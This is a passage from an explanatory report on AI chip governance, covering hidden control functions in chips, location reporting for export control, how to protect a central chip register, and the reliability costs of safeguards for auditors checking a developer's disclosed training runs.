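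A hidden control function would sit in the chip's circuits or in its built-in software, which customers usually can't replace. It would wait for a command to slow the chip, switch it off or copy data. A customer can't rule this out by testing. If the command were a secret 128-bit number, trying all 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. No public evidence shows that the H20 has such a function, but customers can't fully confirm Nvidia's denial. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, is more like a report that the customer can inspect, because Nvidia says it only reads data. The customer still has to check each update, since a new version could do more.

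Control functions can be dangerous even when the manufacturer means well. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek phone network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The manufacturer had included these functions for lawful police wiretaps. Similarly, if AI chips had a remote off switch, an attacker who stole the right key could shut down thousands of machines.

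Making a chip's location report inspectable weakens it as an export control tool, because a smuggler can also inspect the report, see when it is sent and block it. Officials could make honest customers less wary by asking for less information. A report that a chip is somewhere outside China reveals much less about a military or commercial site than a street address would, but it can't show that the chip has moved from a declared buyer in Malaysia to an undeclared one in Thailand.

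### A register worth stealing

BIS would be the obvious agency to keep a central register of chips, sites and customers, but hackers have broken into its computers before. In 2006 intruders operating through Chinese servers did enough damage that the bureau replaced hundreds of workstations, though it said it had found no evidence of stolen data. In 2023 a hacking group that a US government review linked to China read the emails of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS.

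The worst American example is a theft that the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment records, disclosed in 2015. Hackers had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people, and US officials blamed China. The government had collected much of this information to vet applicants for security clearances, so the theft gave a foreign intelligence service a list of people it could try to recruit.

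A chip register would combine facts that are fairly harmless on their own. A foreign military could use the addresses and chip counts to choose targets for sabotage, and a rival chip maker would get Nvidia's customer list with quantities.

One safeguard is to split the register among three organisations. The first would link chip identifiers to site codes, the second would link the codes to addresses, and the third would hold the customers' names. An intruder would have to break into all three to link a chip to its address and customer. If buyers of used servers can check serial numbers against the register, the operator should log these queries and limit their number. A company that asks about 5,000 serial numbers in a row may be reconstructing a competitor's inventory.

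Scrambling the serial numbers would add less protection than it seems to. A common method replaces each number with a hash, a code that nobody can directly reverse. But if serial numbers have ten digits, there are only 10 billion of them, and a thief with a good graphics card could hash them all within minutes and look up the matches. To prevent this, the operator would need to include a secret key in the calculation and store the key separately from the database.

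Splitting the register also makes diversion harder to notice. An analyst who sees only site codes can't tell that ten small sites belong to one owner. Investigators could combine the files for a particular case if two of the organisations approved, but they would first need grounds for suspicion, which often come from searching the whole register.

### What protection costs an auditor

The same trade-off affects a third-party auditor who checks whether a developer with 50,000 H100s disclosed every large training run of the past quarter.

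| Safeguard | How it would work | What it costs in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | The auditor sees how long each job ran and on how many chips, but not code or customers' names | It can't confirm what a job was for |
| Vetted staff | Auditors pass background checks, declare outside income and wait before joining a competitor | Fewer qualified people can take part, so they check less |
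| On-premises review room | Auditors read records on the developer's computers and take out only approved notes | They depend on the developer's machines to show complete records |
| Separated duties | One auditor picks the sample, another reads the records and a third approves what leaves | Nobody may see enough to notice a pattern across the records |
| Logged queries | The system records every search | The developer can prepare for the next question if it reads the log during the audit |
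| Short retention | The auditor deletes raw records soon after reporting | It can't recheck them when a new suspicion arises |
| Summary findings | The report gives only results and confidence levels | Readers can't find mistakes in the analysis |

Least access can prevent an auditor from confirming a claim even when the developer withholds only a small share of its chips. Suppose the developer keeps 5,000 of its 50,000 chips off limits because they serve a government customer. Over 91 days, these provide 10.9 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation. This exceeds the audit's threshold of 10^25, so the auditor can't confirm the claim, however carefully it checks the other 45,000 chips. Managed access could help if the developer shows the auditor the total chip-hours for the closed section and hides the rest. Otherwise the auditor can honestly give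 an opinion on only 90 percent of the chips, which isn't enough to determine whether the claim is true.

Auditors and developers can reduce some of these drawbacks. A neutral party can hold the query log until the audit is over, so that the developer can't use it to see what the auditor is investigating. Before deleting the raw records, the auditor can keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each file while the developer stores the originals securely. If doubts arise later, the developer produces the file and the auditor uses the fingerprint to check whether it has been changed. This works only if the contract requires the developer to keep the originals, since a fingerprint can't restore a missing file.

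A second auditor can make up for part of what a summary leaves out by examining the same raw records in the same room and reporting separately whether it reached the same result. Giving a second auditor access increases the risk of a leak, so this is worth doing mainly for claims that a government or a rival developer will rely on.
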